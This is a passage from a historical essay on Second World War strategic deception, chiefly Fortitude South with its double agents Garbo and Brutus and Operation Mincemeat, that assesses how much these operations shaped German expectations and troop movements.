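A fake might be more convincing than a real document because the deceiver chooses how the enemy will find it and can write it to suit what the enemy already thinks. A genuine plan lost by accident may arrive in a way that looks too convenient. But ten cases are very few, and they are probably not typical. Heuer pointed out that historians and the public remember successful deceptions better than operations without any deception. Similarly, a headquarters that captures a real plan and quietly uses it may attract less attention than one that throws it away.

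The ten cases are also only indirect evidence for Magruder's principle. A proper test would record whether each plan agreed with what its recipients expected before they saw it. Recipients may have believed the documents that fitted their expectations and rejected the rest, genuine or not. Or they may have rejected the real plans because of how they obtained them, as the Belgians did.

### A random sample of battles

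For the more recent *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington drew a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30 to 53% of them. Earlier estimates, based on cases chosen differently, were above 80%.

The way Whaley selected his cases could explain the higher figure. Of the 67 strategic operations in his main tables, 56, or 84%, involved deception. But he included an operation only if it involved surprise or deception, so the percentage does not show how common deception is in war generally. Skeffington's lower estimate is a better guide to that, although a sample of 40 battles still leaves wide uncertainty.

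Random sampling would also test Magruder's principle more fairly, because it does not favour battles that ended in surprise. Deceptions that left no record would still be hard to find, and 40 battles are far too few. At Skeffington's rates, they would contain between 12 and 21 deceptions. If about one in six went against what the target believed, as in the 1980 table, only two or three would be of that kind. To find as many deceptions as the CIA's researchers had, someone would need to study roughly 250 to 440 randomly chosen battles and judge what the defender expected before each one.

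## Fortitude South and the double agents, 1944

Fortitude South was the Allied plan to make the Germans expect the main invasion of France at the Pas de Calais, before and after the Normandy landing on 6 June 1944. German commanders had expected a landing near Calais well before the plan began. Many of the papers explaining their reasons survive, and they help to distinguish the beliefs the Allies encouraged from those they created.

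### What the Germans already believed

The Canadian Army Headquarters Historical Section's *The Campaign in North-West Europe* (1951) translates many of the German records, including an October 1943 report by Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west. He considered the Channel coast his most important front because the sea crossing, the Allies' supply route and the distance to the German frontier were all shortest there. England also offered the best bases for aircraft and airborne troops, and a successful landing would put the German forces in the rest of France in a difficult position. Rundstedt knew his defences were strongest on this front, but he thought the Allies would attack it anyway, with their strongest forces.

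His reasons applied best to the narrow eastern end of the Channel, around Calais. He also mentioned Normandy, but as the site of a possible local attack to win a bridgehead and a good harbour.

Hitler had another reason to expect the landing near Calais, because he planned to bombard England with new long-range weapons from launching sites near the Channel. In a directive of 3 November 1943, he argued that the Allies would have to attack those sites. General Hans von Salmuth, whose Fifteenth Army guarded the coast around Calais, made the same argument in December. Rundstedt agreed that the main attack would probably come near the mouth of the Somme, just south of Calais, but warned that nobody could be sure until the landing began.

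Starkey, a mock invasion the Allies staged in the Channel in September 1943, seems unlikely to have planted these ideas. According to the Canadian Army Headquarters Historical Section, the Germans were already focused on the Pas de Calais by then, and their generals had long predicted an invasion there.

Hitler later began to worry about Normandy as well. On 4 March 1944 he named Normandy and Brittany as particularly threatened. By early May he was demanding more troops for the Cotentin, the Norman peninsula with the port of Cherbourg. Alfred Jodl, the high command's chief of operations, told Rundstedt's headquarters that the Cotentin would be the enemy's first target. The Canadian historians suggested, only as a guess, that Hitler had learned something from Cicero, a German spy who was photographing secret British documents. MI5's *Agent GARBO* oversimplifies when it describes Calais as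 the landing site Hitler had thought most likely all along.

Other commanders had doubts too. In April Admiral Krancke, the naval commander in the west, thought the Allies would land between Boulogne and Cherbourg, quite possibly in the Cotentin. The view of Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the armies on the Channel coast under Rundstedt, is less clear. His chief of staff wrote after the war that Rommel had asked in May for control of an anti-aircraft corps, which could have strengthened the part of Normandy where the Allies landed. But on 5 June Rommel's headquarters still expected the main landing north of the Seine, towards Calais.

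Hitler could worry about Normandy and still expect the decisive attack at Calais. In January Jodl told him the Allies would attack several outlying places to disperse the German forces, then launch their main assault across the Channel, and Hitler agreed. In late May he told Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, that he expected diversionary landings, then a bridgehead in Normandy or Brittany, and finally the real second front across the Straits of Dover. American codebreakers were reading Oshima's reports to Tokyo.

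Oshima's report arrived too late to shape the Allied plan, but it showed the deceivers that their story matched what Hitler already expected. The Allies had also used Ultra decrypts to identify most of the German divisions in France, though not always their exact positions.

### The Double Cross system

The Allies had an unusually good way of sending the Germans false reports. According to *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001), MI5 controlled every German agent in Britain by the second year of the war. Arthur Owens, one of the first agents, had offered to work for MI5 in 1938. The Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, trusted him enough to give him a radio transmitter and told new agents to contact him when they arrived. He passed their names to MI5. Germany sent 21 agents to Britain ahead of its planned invasion in 1940. Twenty surrendered or were captured, and the other killed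 himself.

MI5 offered captured agents the chance to work for Britain, and its officers supervised what those who accepted wrote or transmitted. Double agents had to send some true information to keep German trust. The Twenty Committee, whose members came from the intelligence services and the armed forces, decided which secrets Britain could safely reveal. Its name was a pun on the Roman numeral XX, a double cross.

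At first British officers disagreed about whether to use the agents mainly to catch other spies or to deceive the enemy. They did both, but saved the most trusted agents for one large deception at a critical moment. The Abwehr sent the agents money, which MI5 used to help pay for the operation.

Ultra let the British follow what happened to reports from Garbo and other agents, because the Abwehr's office in Madrid radioed them to Berlin. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, lists a German naval order intercepted at 00:57 on 6 June that reached the Admiralty in London at 03:29, but another signal, intercepted 15 minutes later, took nearly twelve hours. The codebreakers could read only what the Germans sent by radio, so they missed conversations and messages that went by landline.

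### Garbo and Brutus

The most important double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. In 1941 he offered to spy for Britain, but British officials turned him away three times. He then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid that he was a fanatical Nazi on his way to London. Instead he went to Lisbon and invented reports from England using a guidebook and some reference works. He had never visited Britain and made mistakes, such as describing men in Glasgow who would do anything for "a litre of wine", but the Germans apparently didn't notice.

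Tavares counts 39 of these invented reports over nine months. British codebreakers could see that Berlin trusted the unknown agent writing them. German submarines prepared to intercept a convoy from Liverpool to Malta that Pujol had made up. Once British intelligence realised who he was, it brought him to London in April 1942.

By 1944, Pujol, codenamed Garbo, and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, had invented 27 sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow, an indiscreet American sergeant and a Welsh nationalist who led a group of fascists in Swansea. With this network, Garbo could plausibly report on troops all over Britain. If a report proved false, he could blame the sub-agent who had supposedly supplied it, and MI5 could remove that sub-agent with an invented illness or arrest.

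The two men wrote 315 letters, averaging 2,000 words each, before Garbo switched almost entirely to radio in August 1943. They wanted to give the Germans as much to read as possible. The official British history of wartime intelligence concludes that the Germans in Spain received so many reports from Garbo that they stopped trying to send other agents to Britain.

Accurate reports that arrived too late to help the Germans could still build their trust in an agent. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo reported by letter that a convoy painted in Mediterranean camouflage had left the Clyde. MI5 had the letter postmarked well before the landings but arranged for it to reach the Germans after the landings had begun. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but that his last reports were "magnificent". By Bayes' rule, they were right to trust Garbo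 more after an accurate report, unless they considered that MI5 might have controlled its timing.

Garbo's German controllers also had their own reasons to trust him. The historian Michael Howard, quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, thought Garbo's early inventions escaped detection because Abwehr officers in comfortable posts such as Madrid and Lisbon felt they were justifying their positions as long as they supplied some kind of information.

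Roman Garby-Czerniawski, whom the British called Brutus, was a Polish air force officer. The Germans captured him and recruited him to spy in England. He reached London in 1942 and promptly offered to work for MI5. As a trained officer, he could describe headquarters and military units in detail, and in 1944 the British told the Germans that he had a liaison post at Patton's headquarters. Weapons and Warfare's *Dummy landing craft*, a popular history article, names him, Garbo and a third agent, Tate, as the main channels for the false picture of the Allied forces. Brutus reported to Paris, Garbo to Madrid and Tate to Hamburg, so Berlin could receive the same story from three offices.

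In January 1944 the Germans told Garbo that they expected a large invasion and wanted him to report on the preparations. Between then and D-Day he exchanged more than 500 radio messages with the Germans in Madrid, about four a day, and they passed his reports to Berlin.

### The false army in the southeast

Planners on General Eisenhower's staff and in the London Controlling Section wrote the story that the agents were to tell. According to Donovan's *Strategic Deception* (2002), its main points were that the Allies believed they needed at least 50 divisions to invade France, could not have them ready before mid-July, and would then cross from the Dover area to the Pas de Calais.

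German intelligence mostly rejected the idea of a delay. In March, Foreign Armies West, the German army's intelligence section for Britain and the United States, received many reports that the Allies might postpone or abandon the invasion. It judged them deceptive and disregarded them. By 9 April, it thought a major attack was possible at any moment. Some commanders, however, expected a delay. On 4 June, Krancke described the Allied preparations as partly a bluff and partly measures for a later invasion.

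The story about Calais depended on the First US Army Group, which General George Patton supposedly commanded in Kent and Essex. MI5 describes it as having 11 non-existent divisions and 150,000 men. The Allies also claimed that it included real units, some of which would actually fight in Normandy. This made the army group more believable because the Germans could find independent evidence that some of its units existed.

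The agents seldom reported the whole plan. They sent small details, such as a badge, a unit or a troop movement, and left German analysts to interpret them. In May Foreign Armies West placed an American corps in southeast England, probably near Folkestone, based on a "reasonably reliable source". It concluded that one or two more American formations were probably nearby. Later that month a "reliable agent" reported the American 83rd Infantry Division near Dover. Since MI5 controlled Germany's agents in Britain, this report probably came from a double agent.

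The Germans could also go on believing a story after the Allies had dropped it. Garbo's network had built up the British 9th Armoured Division as a likely assault unit, and its panda badge seems to have helped, because German readers associated "panda" with "panzer". In January 1944 MI5 learned that the division had no part in Fortitude South, and it gradually dropped the division from the network's reports. Yet on 5 June Foreign Armies West still believed the division was moving towards the harbours of the lower Thames.

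An American signals unit supported the agents by imitating the radio traffic of Patton's headquarters and the units under it. To seem real, the false army group also had to observe the radio silence that the Allies ordered on 5 June for the actual invasion. The Eisenhower Foundation (2025) describes a message from some time between 6 and 11 June that allowed the group to transmit again.

The Allies also displayed dummy landing craft in the southeast, but these do not seem to have impressed the Germans much before the invasion. On 25 May, Foreign Armies West reported that Dover and Folkestone had only slightly more landing craft than in July 1943, while the harbours from Portsmouth west to Falmouth had enough to carry about ten divisions. These harbours were much better placed for Normandy than for Calais, but the analysts took the count mainly as a sign that the Allies were nearly ready.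 They had not ruled Normandy out, and two days earlier they had called for special alertness in the middle and western Channel.

Bombing could reveal the landing place, so the Allies spread their attacks. WW2Days' *Operation Fortitude Deception Ready for Live Testing*, a page on a popular history site, reports that they bombed and photographed the Pas de Calais twice as heavily as Normandy. They also destroyed bridges over the Seine, which lies between the two. Rundstedt recognised on 5 June that this would hamper German movements whichever side of the river the Allies landed on. The same day, Rommel's staff listed the attacks on these bridges, along with the bombing between Dunkirk and Dieppe, as confirming the landing place they had already assumed. The attacks on the bridges were weak evidence for either landing place, but Rommel's staff treated them as support for what they already believed,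 as the experiments described earlier would suggest.

### After the landing

The planners had always intended to keep up the threat to Calais after D-Day, so they needed to explain the landing in Normandy. Their new story was that Normandy was a diversion to draw in the German reserves, and that Patton would then make the main attack at Calais. Eisenhower later wrote that the Allies kept troops, ships and dummy ships in southeast England for as long as possible to support this story.

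Garbo also had to warn the Germans about D-Day, because they might have stopped trusting so large a network if it had missed the invasion. On 5 June he asked Madrid to listen for an urgent message at three the next morning. He planned to report that troops at Southampton had received their equipment for the crossing, including vomit bags, but the German radio operator did not come on the air. Garbo complained angrily, and MI5 thought the episode made him seem even more reliable to the Germans.

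The Germans would have learned little from the warning, even if they had heard it. The second part of the Canadian Army Headquarters Historical Section's *The Campaign in North-West Europe* uses the German war diaries to show that both German armies on the French side of the Channel had reports of parachutists and had ordered their highest state of alert by 1.45 a.m. that night, more than an hour before Garbo's message was due.

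The Germans also suspected a second landing before Garbo told them to expect one. In its estimate for 6 June, Foreign Armies West noted that the First US Army Group, with about 25 divisions around the Thames, had not yet joined the battle, and neither had another 10 or 12 divisions in central England and Scotland. It concluded that the Allies were planning another large operation, perhaps near the narrowest part of the Channel. Rundstedt thought other landings would probably follow Normandy, and Rommel's headquarters expected another large attack on the Channel coast.

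### What the deception added

| German belief | When it appears in the records | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| The main landing would come across the narrow part of the Channel | October and November 1943 | Rundstedt's and Hitler's own reasoning |
| The Allies would first attack elsewhere to disperse German forces | January 1944 | Jodl's and Hitler's own reasoning |
| The First US Army Group had about 25 divisions waiting near the Thames | 6 June 1944 | Fortitude South |
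| Britain held about 75 divisions before D-Day | 5 June 1944 | False Allied reports, which German intelligence itself enlarged |

The last row adds up the divisions that Foreign Armies West placed in southern England (about 60), central England (about ten) and Scotland (five or six). Eisenhower had fewer than 40 ready to send to France.

This difference mattered a great deal once the landing had begun. On 6 June Rommel's headquarters estimated that about ten Allied divisions and three or four parachute divisions were attacking in Normandy. With 75 divisions in Britain, the Allies would have had more than 60 left for another invasion. With fewer than 40, they would have had about 25 left and would have needed most of those to reinforce Normandy. A German analyst who knew the true figure could still have expected a second landing, but would have struggled to explain which troops would carry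 it out.

A second invasion also required ships, and by German estimates the Allies had enough. On 25 May Foreign Armies West had counted enough ships and landing craft for about 16½ divisions. If the Normandy attack used enough for ten, the Allies could still land six more.

Hitler already believed that Calais was a sensible place to land and that the Allies might begin with a diversion. The most important belief the deceivers added was that a large force was waiting in England. It fitted the existing beliefs well, because such a force could carry out the attack that the Germans already expected.

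### Garbo's message of 9 June

Garbo combined these beliefs in his most important message. Kelly's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* prints a translation of the version that Madrid sent to Berlin on 9 June. Garbo said he had met three of his agents, Donny, Dick and Dorick, in London the day before, though all three were invented. He reported that many troops in southeast and eastern England had taken no part in the invasion, and argued that the Normandy landing was a "red herring" to tie down German forces before the decisive attack elsewhere.

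Garbo said the attack would probably come at the Pas de Calais. The Allies had been bombing the area, the waiting troops were well placed to attack it, and the nearest airfields could support a landing there. The last two points resemble the reasons Rundstedt had given in October 1943. Garbo added that another source, Amy, had told him there were 75 divisions in England before the invasion. Amy was also imaginary, but the figure almost exactly matched the German estimate of 5 June.

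MI5 describes Garbo's original message as very long, but Madrid passed on a version of only a few sentences. Madrid encrypted this version on an Enigma machine and addressed it to Herold, a code name that probably meant Jodl. The British intercepted and decrypted it.

Kelly treats the decrypt as evidence that German intelligence had fallen for the deception. It shows that Abwehr officers in Madrid thought the report important enough to send on, but not what the high command thought of it. Coldspur quotes a warning that information could satisfy the Abwehr without convincing the high command or affecting German policy.

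Better evidence comes from the German copy of the message, which Roger Hesketh discussed in his report on Fortitude. On the evening of 9 June it reached the high command, where an intelligence officer, Friedrich-Adolf Krummacher, read it before it went to Jodl. Krummacher noted on the copy that the message confirmed "the view already held by us" that the Allies would attack again elsewhere, and added his guess, "Belgium?", in brackets.

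## Operation Mincemeat and the fear of a Balkan landing, 1943

Before the Normandy landing, most German commanders expected the main attack in the wrong place, but in the Mediterranean a year earlier they were right at first. At Casablanca in January 1943, Allied leaders decided to invade Sicily once they had won in Tunisia. Ultra decrypts showed that in February and March the Germans also thought Sicily the most likely target. *Deception and the Mediterranean Campaigns of 1943-1944* (Browne, 1986) describes how British deceivers therefore used another of Hitler's beliefs, that a landing in the Balkans would do Germany far more damage.

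### Why Hitler feared for the Balkans

Germany depended on the Balkans for oil, copper, chromium and bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. At a conference on 19 May 1943, Hitler listed what Germany stood to lose there and added that a defeat would shake its allies. He also feared that Turkey might join the Allies and that Germany's partners in the Balkans would then lose confidence. Italian divisions helped to garrison the area, but he told his generals they could not depend on the Italians. German reinforcements for Greece would have to use a single railway line, which aircraft and partisans could attack. In Italy, by contrast, the Germans thought they could seal off the peninsula.

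Hitler feared a Balkan landing without any prompting from deceivers, but the British had helped to persuade the Germans that the Allies had enough troops for one. "A" Force, the British deception staff in Cairo under Dudley Clarke, had been simulating a threat to the Balkans since 1941. In 1942 it began a plan to exaggerate Allied strength in the Middle East by about a third.

Browne thinks this work had already led Hitler, by 12 December 1942, to expect a major landing in the eastern Mediterranean the following spring. But the transcript of that day's conference shows only that Hitler was thinking about the region and was not yet sure that anyone would land there. Jodl summarised the views of an agent who thought the Allies had planted the rumours of attacks on Crete and the Aegean islands to draw German troops from other theatres. The agent expected no attack before the spring, and thought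 the Allies were more likely to move troops to Syria than to the Aegean. Hitler agreed with the agent.

### Plan Barclay

"A" Force set out its deception for the invasion of Sicily in Plan Barclay, dated 10 April 1943. In the false story, the Allies would bomb Italy but not invade it until later. The British Twelfth Army would land in the Peloponnese, the southern part of mainland Greece, while another force attacked Crete. The Allies would then bring Turkey into the war and advance towards Bulgaria. Farther west, Patton would attack Sardinia and Corsica, and the British general Harold Alexander would land in southern France.

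The Twelfth Army existed only in the deceivers' story. Browne lists units that add up to eleven divisions and a tank brigade, while Bacon gives the army twelve divisions. Bacon also reports that the German high command came to believe there were twice as many Allied divisions in the eastern Mediterranean as there really were.

The planners gave each false landing a date and then postponed all of them twice.

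| False target | Original date | After one postponement | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Crete | 26 May | 26 June | 24 July |
| Peloponnese | 28 May | 28 June | 26 July |
| Sardinia and Corsica | 4 June | 2 July | 31 July |
| Southern France | 6 June | 4 July | 4 August |

The planners meant the Germans to hear of the last postponement by 21 June. The real landing was due on 10 July, when anyone who believed the revised dates would have expected two more quiet weeks. The planners chose false dates around the end of the month because the nights were moonless then, and they thought the Germans would expect a fleet to sail in darkness. The real operation needed some moonlight for its glider pilots and parachutists.

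As in Britain, double agents passed on the story in small pieces. In the Middle East the British usually kept a captured agent locked up while their own staff sent messages in his name. One such agent, Quicksilver, supposedly reported from Lebanon to the Abwehr's office in Athens.

The deceivers also had a real invasion force, so they needed to disguise only where and when it would land. They displayed dummy landing craft and 200 dummy aircraft in Egypt and eastern Libya. Staff officers bought Greek currency, looked for Greek interpreters and put up notices in Greek near the docks. They issued maps of Crete and the Peloponnese to units bound for Sicily. These preparations misled many Allied soldiers too, so any who talked carelessly were likely to repeat the false story.

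The feigned threat to southern France failed, and Browne concludes that no German believed in it. General Henri Giraud, the French commander in North Africa, refused to allow bombing raids on France from there, and the Allies were short of aircraft anyway. Barclay thus succeeded with a story that matched a strong German fear and failed with one that didn't. This fits Magruder's principle, but the lack of bombing might explain the failure equally well.

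### The body and the letters

Officers in London devised Operation Mincemeat, a single trick to support Barclay. Downing's *The corpse that fooled Hitler* describes a precedent, the crash of an RAF flying boat off Cadiz in September 1942. The crash killed a courier carrying details of the coming Allied landings in North Africa, including the date. Spain recovered the dead and handed them over to Britain. Two British intelligence officers, Ewen Montagu and Charles Cholmondeley, proposed staging a similar accident.

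The British used the body of Glyndwr Michael, a vagrant who, according to the University of Plymouth, had died from eating rat poison. Browne gives the cause as pneumonia, but the story had been unreliable since Montagu published his version in 1953. Macintyre's *Operation Mincemeat* explains that Montagu wrote his book at the government's request to conceal certain facts, and that parts of it are deliberately misleading. Montagu could not mention Ultra, for instance.

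The two officers gave the dead man the identity of Major William Martin of the Royal Marines, along with theatre ticket stubs, bus tickets, a letter from his father and an unpaid bill for an engagement ring. The British Chiefs of Staff and Churchill approved the plan in April 1943, and Churchill insisted that Eisenhower be told. A submarine then carried the body in a canister of dry ice from Scotland to the Spanish coast near Huelva, where a German agent was working. The body came ashore on 30 April with a courier's case attached, as though Martin's aircraft had crashed on its way from England to Algiers.

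The most important letter in the briefcase was from General Archibald Nye, vice chief of the Imperial General Staff, to Alexander, who was to command the ground forces in the invasion of Sicily. Nye wrote as one old friend to another about two operations. The first was a landing in Greece by British forces from the Middle East. The deceivers called it Husky, the real code name for the invasion of Sicily. The second, Brimstone, was in the western Mediterranean. Nye did not name its target, but a joke about sardines in Lord Mountbatten's letter to Admiral Cunningham pointed to Sardinia.

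Nye also mentioned that Sicily was the cover target for Brimstone, meaning the place the Allies wanted the Germans to expect an attack. The claim gave the Germans a false explanation for evidence the Allies could not hide. The Allies had to bomb Sicily's airfields and gather ships within reach of the island, and somebody might talk.

The likelihood ratio shows why the deception could work. Suppose a German analyst thinks the Allies are four times as likely to bomb Sicilian airfields heavily if they plan to invade Sicily than if they plan to invade Sardinia. If he then comes to believe that Sicily is the cover target, he will expect heavy bombing there in either case. The ratio falls to about 1, and the bombing is no longer much evidence of where the Allies will land. Similarly, if a German agent heard that troops were preparing for Husky, his superiors would take this as evidence of a landing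 in Greece.

The trick was also risky. If the Germans had recognised the letters as fakes, they could have guessed that Sicily was the real target.

### From Huelva to Berlin

The Spanish authorities let the Germans copy the documents. The *War Diary of the German Naval Staff*, translated by the US Office of Naval Intelligence (1948), records part of the reaction in Berlin. On 11 May the head of German naval intelligence reported that the Army General Staff considered the letters authentic. The army also thought the plans quite possible, in both the places and the forces they named. The next day he called the captured mail "without a doubt authentic", but added that the letters seemed to describe only partial or secondary operations.

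The high command took them more seriously. On 12 May it radioed Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in Italy, and the commander in the southeast. The message, which Browne prints in translation, cited an "absolutely reliable" source for its warning of large landings in both the eastern and western Mediterranean. According to the message, the British 56th Division would land near Kalamata in Greece and the 5th Division near Cape Araxos, and the Germans should also expect a feint against the Dodecanese islands. If both divisions took part at full strength, the landing in Greece was probably two or three weeks away.

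History of War's *Operation Mincemeat* dates the British decoding of this message to 14 May. It gave London excellent feedback on the Greek half of the plan, but less on the Sardinian half. The codebreakers noted that the high command had apparently sent some recipients further information separately, presumably on the western Mediterranean. They had not seen it, so they could not tell from this message alone whether the Germans believed there would be a landing in Sardinia.

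Hitler's opinion appears in *High Command of the Kriegsmarine*, the minutes of a visit to Rome by Admiral Karl Dönitz, the head of the German navy. Italian admirals told Dönitz on 12 May that they expected the Allies to attack Sardinia before Sicily. Sardinia would be easier to reach until the Allies cleared the minefields between Tunisia and Sicily, which would take one to four weeks. Mussolini and Kesselring thought Sicily more likely. Mussolini pointed to repeated reports in British newspapers of how much shipping the Allies would save if they could sail freely through the Mediterranean.

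When Dönitz reported to Hitler on 14 May, Hitler disagreed with Mussolini about Sicily and thought the captured letters confirmed the assumption that the main attacks would fall on Sardinia and the Peloponnese. He used the letters much as Krummacher used Garbo's message a year later, to support what the Germans already believed.

Others had been thinking about Sardinia and the Aegean. On 1 May, the day after the body came ashore, the Italian navy wanted to keep submarines on patrol off Sardinia because it expected a landing there. On 10 May the German naval staff discussed its plans for after the loss of Tunisia and concluded that the Aegean needed reinforcements. The diary entry on that discussion does not mention the letters.

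### The forces that moved

On 12 May, according to History of War, the Germans made defending Sardinia and the Peloponnese their top priority in the Mediterranean. A week later Hitler told Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, chief of the high command, that Germany had no armoured forces in the Peloponnese. He had decided to send a panzer division, which could only come from the west. He chose the 1st Panzer Division, which went from France to Greece.

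| Area | German reinforcements, May to July 1943 |
|---|---|
| Greece | The 1st Panzer Division from France, and an air force field division that was already on its way by 19 May |
| Sardinia | The 90th Panzer Grenadier Division |
| Southern France | Two parachute divisions from northern France, ready to counterattack if the Allies landed in Sardinia |
| Sicily | The 15th Panzer Grenadier Division, formed from troops who had been on their way to Africa, and the Hermann Göring Division, which began to arrive around 20 June |

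Unlike Fortitude South, this deception worked by getting the enemy to move. Hitler sent an armoured division from France to southern Greece, which he would hardly have done unless he expected trouble there. The move gave the deceivers better feedback than inaction, which can have other causes. The German garrison in Norway, for example, stayed in place in 1944 for Hitler's own reasons.

The total German force in the Balkans grew much more. Bacon puts the increase at ten divisions, from 8 to 18, and Browne says ten divisions moved there between March and 10 July. The letters cannot explain all of this growth, because some of it came before them. The new divisions also fought partisans and prepared to replace the Italians if Italy left the war. German aircraft in Greece and Crete rose from 125 to 265 between the fall of Tunisia in May and the landing in Sicily.

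The historian Michael Howard, whom Bacon quotes, called Mincemeat "perhaps the most successful deception operation in the war". The evidence from Greece supports this better than the evidence from Sicily, where the Germans still built up a force of two divisions. The Allies drew attention to Sicily on 11 June by capturing Pantelleria, a small island nearby, for its airfield. Browne thinks this convinced Kesselring that Sicily was next and led him to send the Hermann Göring Division there. But on 27 June Kesselring warned his forces that Sardinia was as likely a target as Sicily, so he was probably less certain than Browne thinks.

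### Sure about Greece, unsure about Sicily

Daniel and colleagues classify Barclay as an ambiguity-increasing deception because it threatened several places and kept changing the dates. Mincemeat was closer to a misleading deception, because it pointed the Germans toward two definite targets and away from a third.

Together, the two plans made the German high command confident enough about a landing in the eastern Mediterranean to name the beaches and the British divisions that would land on them. In the west, the Germans remained unsure and split their forces between Sardinia and Sicily. This still helped the Allies, because the division in Sardinia could not defend the Sicilian beaches.

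Italian intelligence was harder to fool. On 1 July the intelligence chief of the Italian Sixth Army, which was defending Sicily, judged the island the most likely target. He thought the first ten days of July would suit the Allies particularly well because the nights were moonless. By 4 July the Italian high command expected a landing in Sicily on the 10th, so the postponements in Barclay had not made it less alert.

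German commanders were still focused on Greece. On 2 July the commander in the southeast reported that the British were preparing to land on its western coast, partly because guerrillas were active there. The Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July and met little resistance on the beaches. A week later Hitler still thought their next major objective was the Balkans, and on 23 July he sent Rommel to take command in Greece.

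## How much Fortitude and Mincemeat changed German decisions

Fortitude South and Mincemeat both reinforced beliefs the Germans already held. Daniel and colleagues counted such deceptions among the "most intractable to evaluate". To measure their effect, a historian has to compare what the Germans did with what they would have done without the deception, but the records cover only what they did.

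### The historians' positions

MI5 makes one of the largest claims for Fortitude South. It says Garbo's message of 9 June deceived the Germans so completely that they kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August. Roger Hesketh also gave Garbo much of the credit in his internal history, arguing that the message stopped an armoured division from going to Normandy. Maxmin's undergraduate thesis at Duke University, *British Double Agents and Operation Fortitude* (2016), names Michael Howard, Ben Macintyre and Michael Donovan among the writers who consider the deception vital to the invasion.

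Mary Kathryn Barbier thinks Fortitude mattered much less. According to HistoryNet's summary of her book *D-Day Deception*, Allied bombing had damaged the French transport network so badly that the German Fifteenth Army, which guarded the coast around Calais, probably could not have reached Normandy in time anyway. The Germans had also expected a landing at Calais from the start. According to Maxmin, Barbier also blames quarrels among the German generals over where to put their reserves, and thinks the invasion would have succeeded without any deception. The German historian Klaus-Jürgen Müller, who worked from German records, was also sceptical of the larger claims.

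Craig Bickell, in a 2000 article in *War and Society*, takes a position between the two. He thinks the deception convinced the Germans until the end of June that Normandy was a major but secondary landing. By August, he thinks, they had stopped expecting another. A forum post by Tidewater, *Operation FORTITUDE (D-Day Deception)*, summarises and quotes the article.

Much of this dispute is about where particular divisions were on particular dates. The Canadian Army Headquarters Historical Section drew on the war diaries of the German headquarters in the west, which can be used to check many of the claims.

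### The moves to Normandy in May

Before D-Day, the deceivers had only limited success in keeping German forces away from Normandy. In May the 21st Panzer Division moved from Rennes in Brittany to Caen, close behind the beaches where the British would land. The Panzer Lehr Division went to Le Mans, and the 91st Airlanding Division to the Cotentin. Tidewater attributes these moves to Rommel, who supposedly expected the invasion in Normandy, but Hitler was also demanding more troops for the Cotentin.

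Three good divisions arrived in Normandy in the month before the landing, so Fortitude South did not leave it undefended. These moves mattered because the 21st Panzer Division was in action on D-Day, and by noon the next day the first units of Panzer Lehr had reached Thury-Harcourt, south of Caen. The Germans might have sent still more troops to Normandy if they had not been worried about Calais.

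### The halt of the 1st SS Panzer Division

Hesketh's case for Garbo depends on the 1st SS Panzer Division, which was in Belgium, east of Antwerp, on D-Day. According to Tidewater's summary of Bickell, Hitler released it for Normandy on 8 June. That night another double agent, Brutus, reported that Patton thought it was time to begin operations around Calais. Hitler cancelled the release on 10 June.

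According to the war diaries, Rommel's headquarters warned the Fifteenth Army at 6.40 a.m. on 9 June that it might lose three divisions, the 1st SS Panzer, the 2nd Panzer and the 84th Infantry. The Fifteenth Army began to receive alerts at 8.55. At 12.55 p.m. Rommel's headquarters told it that the high command had definite information about an Allied landing on the Belgian coast the next morning. The army then went to its highest state of alert, and the diary doesn't mention giving up divisions again. Two days later, the army learned that it would get more divisions.

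Garbo's message did not reach the high command until that evening, so it cannot have caused the alert. It may still have given Hitler another reason to hold the division back on 10 June. The timing also helps explain why the intelligence officer Krummacher wrote "Belgium?" on the German copy, even though Garbo had named the Pas de Calais. Krummacher was reading the message several hours after the Belgian alert.

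The timing fits Brutus better, since he had reported the night before. But he pointed to Calais rather than Belgium, and the diary does not name the source of the "definite information". German intelligence also had other signs. On 8 June Foreign Armies West noted that British reconnaissance orders showed an interest in the German defences around Liège and Maastricht. Allied radio had told fishermen from Norway to Belgium to return to harbour. None of the forces the Germans believed were waiting in southeast England had yet appeared in Normandy. The analysts took this as a sign that the Allies were saving them for use elsewhere, but many had not appeared because they did not exist.

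There is good evidence that fear of a second landing held the division back, but no good evidence that Garbo or Brutus caused the halt. Some German officers didn't share the fear. Admiral Krancke recorded on 9 June that Rundstedt was certain of a landing in Belgium the next day, but added that he himself did not believe it.

The halt was also short. On 12 June Hitler decided to send the 1st SS Panzer Division to Normandy "in the near future". On 15 June the Fifteenth Army issued the order, because an infantry division was arriving from Denmark to take its place. Tidewater dates the release to 17 June, when the replacement was due to be available. By 25 June only about half of the panzer division had reached the area west of Paris, and parts of it were still travelling on 5 July.

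The alert and the wait for a replacement therefore caused a delay of about six days, while the journey took at least ten. The 2nd Panzer Division, which Rommel's headquarters had named in the same warning, was fighting in Normandy by 14 June.

### The 116th Panzer Division and the infantry

The 116th Panzer Division waited much longer, spending six weeks out of the battle. On D-Day it was in reserve just north of the Seine, and from the middle of June it stood behind the coast near Dieppe in case the Allies landed there. The high command released it at 12.30 a.m. on 19 July, after a British attack had broken into the German lines east of Caen.

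Its position near Dieppe is a reminder that the Germans were not simply waiting for a landing at Calais. Their expectations kept changing.

| Date | Who expected a second landing | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Rundstedt | The Belgian coast, the next day |
| 18 June | Rommel's headquarters | Between Dieppe and Le Havre, within a few days |
| 19 June | Rommel's headquarters | Around Cap Gris-Nez, near Calais, or between the Somme and Le Havre |
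| 26 June | Jodl | Near Dieppe |
| 26 June | Hitler | Probably Brittany, unless the Allies wanted to capture the flying-bomb sites |
| 3 July | Rommel's headquarters | On either side of the Somme and as far south as the Seine |

The deceivers had tried to convince the Germans that an attack would come at one particular, false place. After the landing, they mostly achieved something closer to an ambiguity-increasing deception, with the Germans guarding a long coast against an attack that might come almost anywhere on it.

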